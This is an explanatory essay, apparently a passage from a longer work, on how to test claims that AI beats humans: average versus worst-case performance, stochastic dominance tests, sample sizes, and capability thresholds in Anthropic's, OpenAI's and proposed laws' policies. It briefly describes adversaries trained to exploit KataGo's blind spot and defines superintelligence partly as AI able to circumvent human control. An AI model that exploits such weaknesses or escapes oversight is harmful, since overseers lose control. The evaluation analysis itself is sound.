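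The two sides are using different criteria. Let $v(p,b)$ be the share of games that player $p$ wins against opponent $b$, and let $w_b$ be how often that opponent turns up. One side compares KataGo with humans by the average over usual opponents, and the other by the worst case over a set $B$ of possible opponents:

$$\sum_b w_b\,v(p,b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{b \in B} v(p,b).$$

The people closest to the research accept both results. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who led the work on defenses, uses the phrase "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

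A player's average win rate depends on its mix of opponents, which can change once an attack is public. Suppose KataGo wins every game against people who play normally but only 10% of its games against people who use the ring attack, while a champion wins 91% against both groups. If a share $s$ of opponents use the attack, KataGo wins $1 - 0.9s$ of its games. The champion then has the better average once $s$ exceeds 10%, even if KataGo plays no worse than before.

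A worst-case comparison has to limit the set of opponents $B$, because a perfect player would beat KataGo and every human, making the comparison a tie. Tseng and colleagues therefore ask whether a program makes losing blunders that a human wouldn't, how much compute it takes to train an opponent that beats it, and whether extra search overcomes its weaknesses. KataGo clearly fails on the first question. It's hard to imagine a strategy that loses to novices but beats a human champion 97% of the time. A champion who lost to such a strategy would also learn from it, whereas a fixed copy of KataGo can keep losing to it indefinitely.

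The claim that KataGo plays better than the best humans in normal games is well supported, but it is false that no human can beat it. Its worst-case performance seems more relevant to the unqualified claim that it has surpassed humans at Go, because choosing awkward positions for the opponent is part of the game.

### Which uses call for which criterion

A professional who studies with KataGo should care about its average strength, because vulnerable rings almost never come up in the games being studied. Average performance is also a reasonable criterion for a system that reads scans, as long as the test covers the kinds of patients and scanners it will be used with.

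The worst case matters when somebody gains from the AI's mistakes, as in fraud detection, spam filtering or network defense. Suppose software catches 99% of forged invoices in a random sample and clerks catch 95%. If the software always accepts one unusual layout, forgers who discover this will use nothing else, and the clerks will then do much better than the software. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading, where other traders could profit from a predictable error. Most road users don't want a crash, so the crash rate per mile of self-driving cars is informative, but it would become a poor guide if people learned how to make the cars fail.

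An evaluator who wants to claim worst-case superiority has to pay people to attack the system and has to report how hard those people tried. The attackers need access to the final version, with all its patches. A patched version of KataGo won 1,000 straight games against an adversary trained on the version before the patch, but those wins don't show how it would do against an adversary trained on the patched version.

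## Testing for dominance with limited data

The invented table leaves out chance, but real studies use samples. A system can lead at every score level in a sample, or trail at one, just by luck, so an evaluator needs a test that can distinguish dominance from chance.

### Which hypothesis the data have to refute

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data might refute. The p-value is the probability, if that claim were true, of getting results at least as unfavorable to it as the observed ones. When the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%, researchers reject the null hypothesis. A higher p-value doesn't show that the null hypothesis is true, because the study may have too little data to refute it.

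This matters for dominance because researchers have usually made dominance the null hypothesis. Suppose doctors read 75% of scans correctly and an AI reads 70%. A researcher gives each side 20 scans and tests the null hypothesis that the AI is at least as good. The hypothesis is false, but the test would reject it only about one time in ten. If the researcher counts a failure to reject as support for dominance, the AI would be judged dominant the other nine times. This would happen even more often with fewer scans, and every time with no data.

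*Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008) makes non-dominance the null hypothesis, because refuting it leaves only dominance. The paper illustrates the difference between refuting dominance and refuting non-dominance with a scale that has only three possible scores. If the scores are 0, 1 and 2, the AI dominates when it has both a smaller share of 0s than humans and a smaller share of scores of 1 or below. The data refute dominance if the AI does clearly worse on either share, but they refute non-dominance only if it does clearly better on both. If it does clearly better on one and about equally well on the other, the data refute neither hypothesis.

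With more possible scores, the test works in the same way. At each score level $z$, it measures the AI's lead in standard errors:

$$t(z) = \frac{\hat F_H(z) - \hat F_A(z)}{\sqrt{\hat F_H(z)\big(1-\hat F_H(z)\big)/N_H + \hat F_A(z)\big(1-\hat F_A(z)\big)/N_A}},$$

where $\hat F_H(z)$ and $\hat F_A(z)$ are the shares of human and AI results at or below $z$ in the samples, and $N_H$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of results. The test uses the smallest $t(z)$. If even that is above 1.645, the usual cut-off for a one-sided 5% test, the evaluator can reject non-dominance.

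### Why nobody can test the whole range

On a continuous scale, this test can never succeed if it covers every score in the samples. Suppose that the lowest score belongs to one person and that every other result is higher. At that score, $\hat F_H = 1/N_H$ and $\hat F_A = 0$, so

$$t = \frac{1/N_H}{\sqrt{(1/N_H)(1-1/N_H)/N_H}} = \sqrt{\frac{N_H}{N_H-1}}.$$

This is 1.05 for ten people and even closer to 1 for ten thousand. It never gets near 1.645, so more data can't help. The same thing happens at the top of the scale. There is always a lowest human score, and one very low score is weak evidence that the AI would never score that low.

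*Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2016) explains that tiny changes in the tails of a distribution can create or destroy dominance. As a result, no test that wrongly declares dominance at most 5% of the time does better than ignoring the data and declaring dominance at random in 5% of studies.

When a scale has few possible scores, a test can still cover all of it if enough results share the lowest score and enough share the highest. Otherwise, Davidson and Duclos recommend testing for restricted dominance, meaning dominance between two chosen scores. If the range runs from 40 to 90, the result holds for everyone who regards all scores below 40 as equally bad and all scores above 90 as equally good. It doesn't cover someone who cares about the difference between 10 and 30.

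An evaluator can fix the range in advance or look for the widest range over which the data refute non-dominance. Davidson and Duclos took the second approach to compare incomes in Britain and the United States, with samples of 25,000 and 49,600. Even with samples this large, they could show that Britain had a smaller share of poor people than the United States only for poverty lines between $1,550 and $5,680.

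AI evaluations are usually much smaller, and the test is too cautious in small samples. In simulations with 64 results on one side and 43 on the other, the test rejected a true null hypothesis only 0.9% of the time, although it was designed to do so 5% of the time. A bootstrap version, which estimates chance variation by repeatedly resampling the observed results, came closer, at 3.3%, and detected real dominance more often. A sequel, Davidson (2008), extended the method to second-order dominance and to correlated samples, such as results from an AI and humans working on the same cases.

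### GPT-4o and the emotions in people's eyes

*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, by Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), took the older approach. The first of its two tests has 36 photographs of people's eyes. For each one, the test-taker chooses which of four words best describes the person's emotion or state of mind. The researchers ran GPT-4o 100 times and used published scores for 17,680 people:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
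|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, across runs | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Humans, across people | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The null hypothesis was that GPT-4o dominates people in the first-order sense. The test gave a p-value of 0.89 (0.995 in the notes to a figure), and the researchers concluded that GPT-4o does dominate. But the table shows that it doesn't dominate in this sample, because at least one person got all 36 photographs right and GPT-4o's best run got 35.

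Many more runs might still show that GPT-4o dominates. After no perfect scores in 100 runs, its true rate of perfect scores could be as high as 3%. Only about 3% of people scored above 0.91, so an even smaller share must have had perfect scores. So 100 runs are too few to tell whether GPT-4o gets perfect scores more or less often than people.

A more limited claim still holds, because GPT-4o scored higher than humans at all nine quantiles that Akben and colleagues compared, from 3% to 97%. Its lead was 0.40 at the 3% quantile, 0.17 at the median and 0.04 at the 97% quantile, where the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.06. Second-order dominance also holds in the sample, because even GPT-4o's worst run scored well above the human mean.

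Some of the published numbers conflict. GPT-4o's lowest run scored 0.84, but its 3% quantile is listed as 0.77 and its 25% quantile as 0.82. No quantile can be below the lowest score, so at least one table must contain an error or use different data. The lead at the low end is large with either set of numbers.

The 100 runs also combine two set-ups. In half of them, GPT-4o first saw ten photographs from the test with the correct answers, while the people got no such examples. The researchers pooled the halves because they found no significant difference between them, which again treats a failure to reject the null hypothesis as proof of it. On their second test, which has 37 photographs of a more diverse group of people, the means were 0.81 without examples and 0.85 with them. The runs varied so little that this gap is about eight standard errors. A comparison using only the 50 runs without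 examples would be cleaner, and GPT-4o would probably still lead by a wide margin.

The result reversed when the researchers let groups vote on each photograph. Human crowds reached an estimated accuracy of 0.998, compared with 0.959 for crowds of GPT-4o runs. On the second test the figures were 0.960 and 0.924. Voting can cancel people's mistakes because different people make different ones, but GPT-4o tended to repeat its own. Part of the human advantage may come from the answer key. If a test's designers keep only photographs for which most people choose the intended word, a large human crowd will agree with the key almost automatically.

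GPT-4o may also have seen the first test during training, since its photographs are widely available. The researchers consider this unlikely for the second test, which is newer, and GPT-4o's lead was similar there. The study therefore gives good evidence that GPT-4o outscored nearly all individuals on these photographs, but not that it dominated them.

### Almost dominance

Restricted dominance relaxes the criterion by ignoring the tails. Another way is to allow a violation anywhere, as long as it is small compared with the lead elsewhere. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, show why one might want this with a choice between one dollar for certain and a gamble that pays a million dollars with a probability of 99% and nothing otherwise. Neither option dominates the other, even in the second-order sense, because a person who has no use for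 more than one dollar would take the certain dollar, though Leshno and Levy doubt that such people exist.

Their measure is the area where the AI's cumulative distribution function is above the humans', as a share of the total area between the two curves:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_{F_A > F_H}\big(F_A(x)-F_H(x)\big)\,dx}{\int \big|F_A(x)-F_H(x)\big|\,dx}.$$

The AI almost dominates if $\varepsilon$ is no larger than a chosen tolerance below 0.5. For the million-dollar gamble, $\varepsilon$ is about one hundred-millionth.

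A given $\varepsilon$ guarantees agreement among everyone who values no point on the scale at more than $1/\varepsilon - 1$ times any other. In the invented table, system X is behind the humans by 10 points at the highest position and ahead by 30, 10 and 5 at the others. Its $\varepsilon$ is $10/55$, or 0.18, so X is the better choice for anyone who values no point at more than 4.5 times another. For W, $\varepsilon$ is $20/80$, or 0.25, and the limit is three times. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5, the limit approaches one, so all points count equally and the criterion becomes a comparison of means.

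Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Dominance*, brought almost dominance into AI research. They used a version that squares the gap between the two sides' quantiles:

$$\varepsilon_2 = \frac{\int_{Q_A<Q_H}\big(Q_A(p)-Q_H(p)\big)^2\,dp}{\int_0^1\big(Q_A(p)-Q_H(p)\big)^2\,dp}.$$

Their null hypothesis is that the violation is at least as large as the tolerance, so a study can't pass just because its sample is small. They applied the test to 510 published comparisons between language-processing models, each with many scores from different random starting points and settings. An ordinary test for first-order dominance found a winner in 0.98% of the comparisons, while the new test found one in all of them.

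A cut-off of 0.5 may be too generous. The violations for the two sides add up to 1, so one side is below 0.5 unless they are exactly equal. Dror and colleagues count any value below 0.5 as a win once they have allowed for chance, though their check with slightly altered copies of the same scores suggests a cut-off of 0.4 to keep false positives below 5%. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *deep-significance*, recommend 0.2 for the same test, to balance false positives against false negatives. Nitsure and colleagues used 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4 side by side, and also developed relative tests, which compare each model's violations with those of the other models.

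These choices would change the verdicts on the invented systems:

| | Area version, $\varepsilon$ | Squared version, $\varepsilon_2$ | Share of quantiles behind humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| System W | 0.25 | 0.23 | 25% |
| System X | 0.18 | 0.09 | 25% |
| Systems Y and Z | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the squared version, neither W nor X passes with a tolerance of 0.08, only X passes with 0.2, and both pass with 0.25. Leshno and Levy admit that the tolerance is subjective. They suggest setting it by experiment, raising the best outcome of a gamble until, say, 95% of people choose it. That could work for money, but for a medical test score the answer would depend on which people one asked.

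Squaring also lets a few terrible results outweigh everything else. In one of the 510 comparisons, between two ways of training a program to find names in text, the declared winner had the lower mean (0.877 against 0.885), the lower median and the lower maximum. It won because the other method occasionally failed almost completely. Calling the winner "almost better at every level" would be misleading. The area version can't produce this result, since any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5 implies a higher mean.

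The area version depends on the scale. If the test's designers changed a score of 90 to 150, X's $\varepsilon$ would rise from 0.18 to 0.61, and X would fail under any tolerance. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues prefer the share of quantiles at which one side is behind, which stays the same under any conversion that preserves the order of scores. But this share ignores how far behind that side is, so W and X both get 25%, even though W is behind by twice as many points.

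*Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to Leshno and Levy's main theorem on almost second-order dominance and proposes a corrected definition. For comparisons of AI with humans, it is probably best to report the size of any violation of dominance and where it occurs, so that readers can apply their own tolerance.

### Testing several conditions at once

To claim that the AI is better in every condition, an evaluator can test each condition at the ordinary 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. Suppose there are ten conditions and the AI is not better in the seventh. The evaluator makes the false claim only if the seventh test wrongly finds the AI better, which happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the other nine tests show. Davidson and Duclos use the same reasoning for score levels and point out that it also applies to social groups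 and environments.

Limited data makes dominance hard to show because it lowers each test's power, the probability of detecting a real lead. Suppose the AI is better in all ten conditions and each test has 80% power. If the tests are independent, the probability that all ten detect the lead is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. On average, two of the ten would miss it. A miss doesn't show that the AI is worse in that condition, nor does a large p-value show dominance.

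Even one condition can need a lot of data. If the AI is right in a share $p_A$ of cases and humans in a share $p_H$, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about

$$n = (1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_H(1-p_H)}{(p_A-p_H)^2}$$

cases on each side. For 75% against 70%, this is about 980. For an 80% chance of success in all ten conditions together, each test needs 97.8% power, which takes about 2,100 cases on each side in every condition.

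Small leads take the most data to confirm. System Z beats the humans by 91 to 90 in condition 4. If these scores are percentages of correct answers, confirming this lead would take about 10,600 cases each for Z and the humans. Z is the only invented system that meets the condition-by-condition criterion, but in practice an evaluator would have great trouble proving that it does.

Testing the AI and the humans on the same cases usually makes a lead easier to detect, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose that only the AI is right on 15% of cases and only the humans are right on 10%. The AI then leads by five points, and about 610 shared cases are enough to detect that lead with 80% power.

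The rules are different for a claim that the AI is better in at least one condition. If it is better in none, ten independent tests at the 5% level will still produce at least one false success about 40% of the time. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance Recap Podcast* compares this to a forecast with a 10% chance of rain today and a 10% chance tomorrow, which makes the chance of rain on at least one of the two days close to 20%.

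The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of ten tests has to reach 0.5%. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. The smallest p-value has to be at most 5%/10, the next 5%/9, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every comparison in a study.

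Often the evaluator only needs to show that the AI is not much worse than humans in any condition. A non-inferiority test can show this. Its null hypothesis is that the AI trails by at least a chosen margin. With a margin of five points and a true lead of five points, the test needs only about 250 cases on each side, because the truth is ten points away from the null hypothesis. For many uses, a reasonable claim would be that the AI is better on average and no more than five points worse in any condition. The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results and explain why a loss of that size would be acceptable to the people in the condition concerned.

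### Repeated runs and small groups of people

All these sample sizes assume independent results. Running a model five times on the same problem gives five results, but if the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on that problem, the last four add little. With $r$ runs per problem and a correlation $\rho$ between runs on the same problem, the variance of the mean is larger than for independent results by a factor of

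$$D = 1 + \rho(r-1).$$

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this for programming problems. Each model had 495 results, from five runs on each of 99 problems, and the median correlation was 0.744. $D$ is then almost 4, so the 495 results carried about as much information as 125 independent ones. Treating them as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for performance on new problems. For performance on these 99 problems, the same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation treated differences between problems as random variation between runs. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether the claim is about the problems in the test or about problems like them.

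GPT-4o's 100 runs all used the same 36 photographs, and its answers barely changed between runs. The runs precisely measure how GPT-4o does on those photographs, but for emotion recognition in general, the sample is closer to 36 observations than to 3,600.

To correct for this, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating standard errors from whole clusters, such as all the runs on one problem or all the questions about one text. When results within a cluster always agree, each cluster counts as one observation, and when they are unrelated, the standard error is the ordinary one. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for this method and warns that with 11 to 20, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

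Small samples can make standard errors misleading even without clusters. An AI that gets 20 out of 20 cases right has an estimated standard error of zero, although its true error rate could be as high as 14%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the usual confidence intervals, which are based on the normal distribution, with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Readings are also clustered by person. If three doctors each read 300 scans, the study has 900 readings but only three doctors. If doctors' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the average accuracy of three randomly chosen doctors has a standard error of at least $8/\sqrt{3}$, or 4.6 points, however many scans they read. A five-point lead over those three would be weak evidence that the AI beats the average doctor. With 26 doctors, the minimum standard error falls to 1.6 points.

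*HugAgent* (2025), which tests how well models predict individual people's beliefs, estimates this uncertainty by resampling its 54 participants 1,000 times. On predicting how people change their beliefs, the highest upper limit for any model was 72.7 and the lower limit for humans was 80.9, so humans were clearly ahead. On inferring people's current beliefs, the intervals overlapped, and the paper does not claim a difference. This rule is cautious, since two 95% intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is significant. An interval for the difference itself would be more informative. The human figure came from only 13 people, who took the test twice, and measured how consistent their answers were.

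### What to report

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* already ask for several of the details that readers need. For a claim that an AI outperforms humans, a short list would be:

- The criterion, the null hypothesis and the range of scores or quantiles tested, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results.
- The numbers of people, cases and runs per case, and how the analysis handles repeated results from the same person or case.
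- The human score with an interval that reflects how many people took part.
- Every condition tested, including those where the AI lost or the result was unclear, and any correction for multiple tests.
- The smallest lead that the study had a good chance of detecting in each condition.
- Any margin or tolerance, the reason for it, and the size and place of every violation in the sample.
- A claim no stronger than the evidence, as Oh recommends for leaderboards. For the emotion study, that would be "higher at nine quantiles from 3% to 97%" instead of "dominates".

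## Writing the comparison into capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a policy or law requires safeguards, a pause or a ban. A developer that has promised to add safeguards at a certain level must use whatever evidence it has to decide whether its models have reached that level, while a hospital can wait for more data before concluding that an AI reads scans better than its doctors. Several thresholds in company policies and proposed laws compare AI with humans, and their wording implies very different criteria.

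### Replacing a whole research staff

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

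The first case compares the AI with an entire organization, so an AI that beats every researcher individually could still fall short. The word "fully" brings the criterion close to condition-by-condition dominance, with each kind of research work as a condition. A model that writes code far better than the staff but can't choose worthwhile projects can't replace them, however high its average performance. But the criterion is a little weaker than strict dominance, because strength in one kind of work can sometimes make up for weakness in another. A model with poorer judgment about which experiments to run might compensate by running ten times as many.

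The cost limit can keep a model below the threshold even when the model is already able to do the work. A model that could do all the work at eight times the staff's cost would not meet the threshold, but it would once its cost fell by 40%, even with no gain in ability.

The second case is an aggregate effect. It doesn't matter which tasks the AI does well, only how fast AI progresses overall, so this case can arise while people still do much of the research. Suppose AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

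$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

If the AI does its share almost instantly, automating half of the work doubles the speed of research.

Doubling the speed of research doesn't double AI progress, however, because progress also comes from growth in computing power. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9×. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' gain, or 81×, in one year. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. Research would therefore have to go three times as fast, and by the formula above, AI would have to take over at least two thirds of the work.

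An earlier version could be read as setting a much lower bar. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that some readers thought doubling might refer to researchers' productivity. In the example, doubling productivity would raise the yearly gain from algorithms from 3× to 9× and the total to 27×, which is only 1.5 times the normal rate of progress. The policy now specifies that overall AI capabilities have to improve twice as fast.

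The new rate also has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. This makes it harder to mistake an unusually good year for automation. But the standard of proof for the cause is low, since automation only has to plausibly explain much of the increase. The trend must also look likely to lead to even faster progress.

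### A "superhuman" research scientist

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their work in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months.

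OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman". The word could describe an agent whose work is better on average than a typical scientist's, or one that outperforms the company's best scientist at every part of the job. These agents might appear at very different times, so OpenAI's own staff can't tell from the threshold when to act.

The lagging indicator is more exact but would probably come too late. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means six, AI would go through six more generations before the indicator was met, making as much progress as in two and a half years at the 2024 pace. That excludes any extra progress made while the pace was rising to five times the 2024 rate. The indicator also depends on deciding when two improvements are equivalent, so people could easily disagree about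 whether the pace had tripled or quintupled.

The High level partly answers this objection, because a model should reach it before Critical. OpenAI expects to need large investments in safety research and security by the time a model is Critical, so it wants to have made significant progress on them by the time one is High. But a model could improve a great deal between the two levels. In this category, High specifically requires stronger security, while Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

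This gap now matters in practice. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model at the High level for self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 17, still uses the High and Critical levels.

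OpenAI uses both test scores and judgment to decide whether a model has reached either level. It sets indicative scores for its automated tests in advance. An internal advisory group then applies what the framework calls "holistic judgment", and the company's leaders make the final decision. Using judgment is sensible when a test turns out to be flawed, but it also means that outsiders can't work out the decision from the published scores.

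### Which people, and in which year

Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons use different human references. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The threshold compares a team that has the AI with a team that has the specialist, so the AI only has to supply the expertise the team lacks.

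OpenAI's High threshold for known biological and chemical threats compares what novices could do with the model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021, rather than comparing AI with people. An AI could give novices meaningful help while being worse than a professional at the same work, so a test of AI against experts could miss that help.

Many of these thresholds specify a year. OpenAI uses 2021 for weapons and 2024 for research, and the baseline for Anthropic's specialist threshold is a world that has only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed year, the baseline would improve along with the AI. Suppose each year's model makes researchers 40% more productive than the last one did. No model would double researchers' productivity compared with the year before, but after three years they would be 2.7 times as productive as at the start.

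In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. If people become more capable mainly by using AI, progress in AI would help raise its own limit.

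OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better.

Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it is an average, so it can hide a large change in a small part of the text. Suppose 1% of the words concern one dangerous subject and the model's probabilities for them rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Its perplexity would fall by only 1.6%. Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people, so someone would have to work out which values correspond to which human abilities.

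Constantin reports that OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI doesn't specify where that limit lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Definitions in proposed laws

A vague threshold is more serious in criminal law, where it can send people to prison, than in a company policy, which the company can revise when it causes trouble. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes a bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would ban AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as AI that someone could easily modify to do so. It would separately ban AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in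 prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

The magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize today's AI. This is a reasonable reading of the first definition, which doesn't specify which humans or how many domains. The best model matched or beat professionals in about 74% of GDPval's comparisons, which cover 44 occupations. If that counts as a broad range, the bill would ban models that many people already use at work, but it might ban none of them if "human" means the best expert in each field.

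Sanders and Casar's summary contains no argument for such a broad definition, but it can be defended. A ban that applied only to AI superior in every domain would be easy to evade, because a developer could leave its model weak in one of them. The ban also has to take effect before anyone builds a dangerous system, and a broad definition leaves more room for error. The second definition addresses the danger directly and would cover a system that was weak in many domains, but nobody can safely test whether an AI could disempower humanity.

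The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has a narrower definition. Artificial superintelligence must have, or be easy to modify to have, all of three characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
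- It may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

"Most" is more exact than "a broad range", but the result still depends on how finely someone divides the domains, as it did for system W's share of conditions won.

This definition matters less in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the bill would set up a testing program rather than ban superintelligence. The program would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent and what to do about it. Developers would have to join if they trained a system with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, regardless of how the system compared with people. Those who refused, or who released such a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

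A limit on computing power is much easier to apply than a comparison with humans, and a developer knows before training starts whether it will exceed the limit. But as algorithms improve, models below the limit can become as capable as those it was meant to cover. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, after two years a developer could match a $10^{26}$-operation model with about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations and stay exempt. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

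The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but points out another gap. Developers wouldn't have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally, even though a superintelligent system could be dangerous before its release.

An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, uses the strictest comparison of the three. It describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all tasks. In the invented table, the wordings would apply to different systems:

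| Reading of the definition | Systems that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least human level in two of the four conditions | W, X, Y and Z |
| At least human level in most conditions | W, X and Z |
| At least human level in every condition | Z |
| Better than the best person in every condition | None, if the best person scores 10 points above the human average |

Z shows how much the last two readings differ. It beats the average human score in every condition, but if the best person scores 10 points more than average, Z scores below that person in every one. The word "essentially" allows a few exceptions, but Z would need one for every condition.

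### Early and late alarms

Suppose a developer released the four invented systems in the order W, X, Y, Z, each time giving up some average performance for more consistent results. A threshold based on the mean would be met at the first release, one based on second-order dominance at the second, one based on first-order dominance at the third, and one based on condition-by-condition dominance at the fourth. If the developer used the last and strictest threshold, it would release the first three systems without extra safeguards, including W, which beats the humans by 25 points in two conditions.

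Limited data makes this difference larger. With many conditions, a developer that waited for proof in every one would usually miss a real threshold crossing, because it would probably fail to detect the AI's lead in at least one of them. If it instead acted on a significant lead in any one condition, without correcting for the number of tests, it would often get false alarms from an AI that only equaled humans.

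Early thresholds can cause false alarms, and each one delays useful products, takes staff away from other work, and may make the next alarm harder to take seriously. Policies can limit these problems by using several thresholds, with mild requirements first and severe ones later, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical levels. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

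A threshold also has to be far enough below the dangerous level to give the developer time to run tests and build safeguards. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs another month to put safeguards in place. If AI is progressing at twice its normal rate, the models could make eight months' worth of normal progress in those four months, so the threshold should be at least that far below the dangerous level. Anthropic publishes full risk reports every three to six months. It also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. These extra analyses would matter a lot at double speed, because six months would bring a year of normal progress.

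### How sure a developer has to be

Even a well-placed threshold leaves the developer to decide how much evidence of a crossing is enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, $F$ the cost of a false alarm, and $M$ the cost of a miss. If the developer acts, it pays $F$ when the model hasn't crossed, for an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. If it waits, it expects to lose $pM$. Acting is better when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

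$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

Both costs are relative to the right decision, so $M$ is the harm that safeguards would have prevented minus their cost.

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when $p$ exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The threshold is about 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equally bad.

Researchers usually want strong evidence before they claim that an AI outperforms humans, but a developer facing a 20-to-1 ratio should add safeguards even if the model has probably not crossed the threshold. When $p$ is 10%, the developer should still act on every alarm even though nine out of ten will be false, so a long record of false alarms doesn't prove that a policy is too cautious.

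The probability at which to act also depends on the response. If a miss would do 200 times as much harm as a short pause, the developer should pause at a probability of 0.5%. If the response is a permanent ban that would do half as much harm as a miss, the probability should be above a third. The same evidence can therefore justify closer monitoring without justifying a ban. This is another problem with the first definition in Sanders and Casar's bill, which attaches extremely severe penalties to a loose criterion.

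The formula uses the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, which isn't the same as a p-value. This probability depends on what the developer believed before the test and on how reliable the test is. Suppose a test flags 80% of models that have crossed and 10% of those that haven't. If the developer gave a new model a 10% chance of having crossed, a flag raises this to 47% and a clean result lowers it to 2.4%. If failing to act on a model that has crossed is 20 times as bad as acting on one that hasn't, the developer should act only after a flag.

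If the developer had started at 20%, a clean result would lower the probability to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = 5.3\%,$$

which is still above the 4.8% limit. The developer should then act whatever the result, so the test is useless for this decision. A test that caught 90% of crossings would bring the probability down to 2.7% after a clean result, and would be worth running.

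Nobody can measure these costs and probabilities precisely, and a developer under commercial pressure may underestimate $M$. But the developer could publish its estimates before the test, so that others could judge whether they were reasonable.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

OpenAI used a low standard of proof in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

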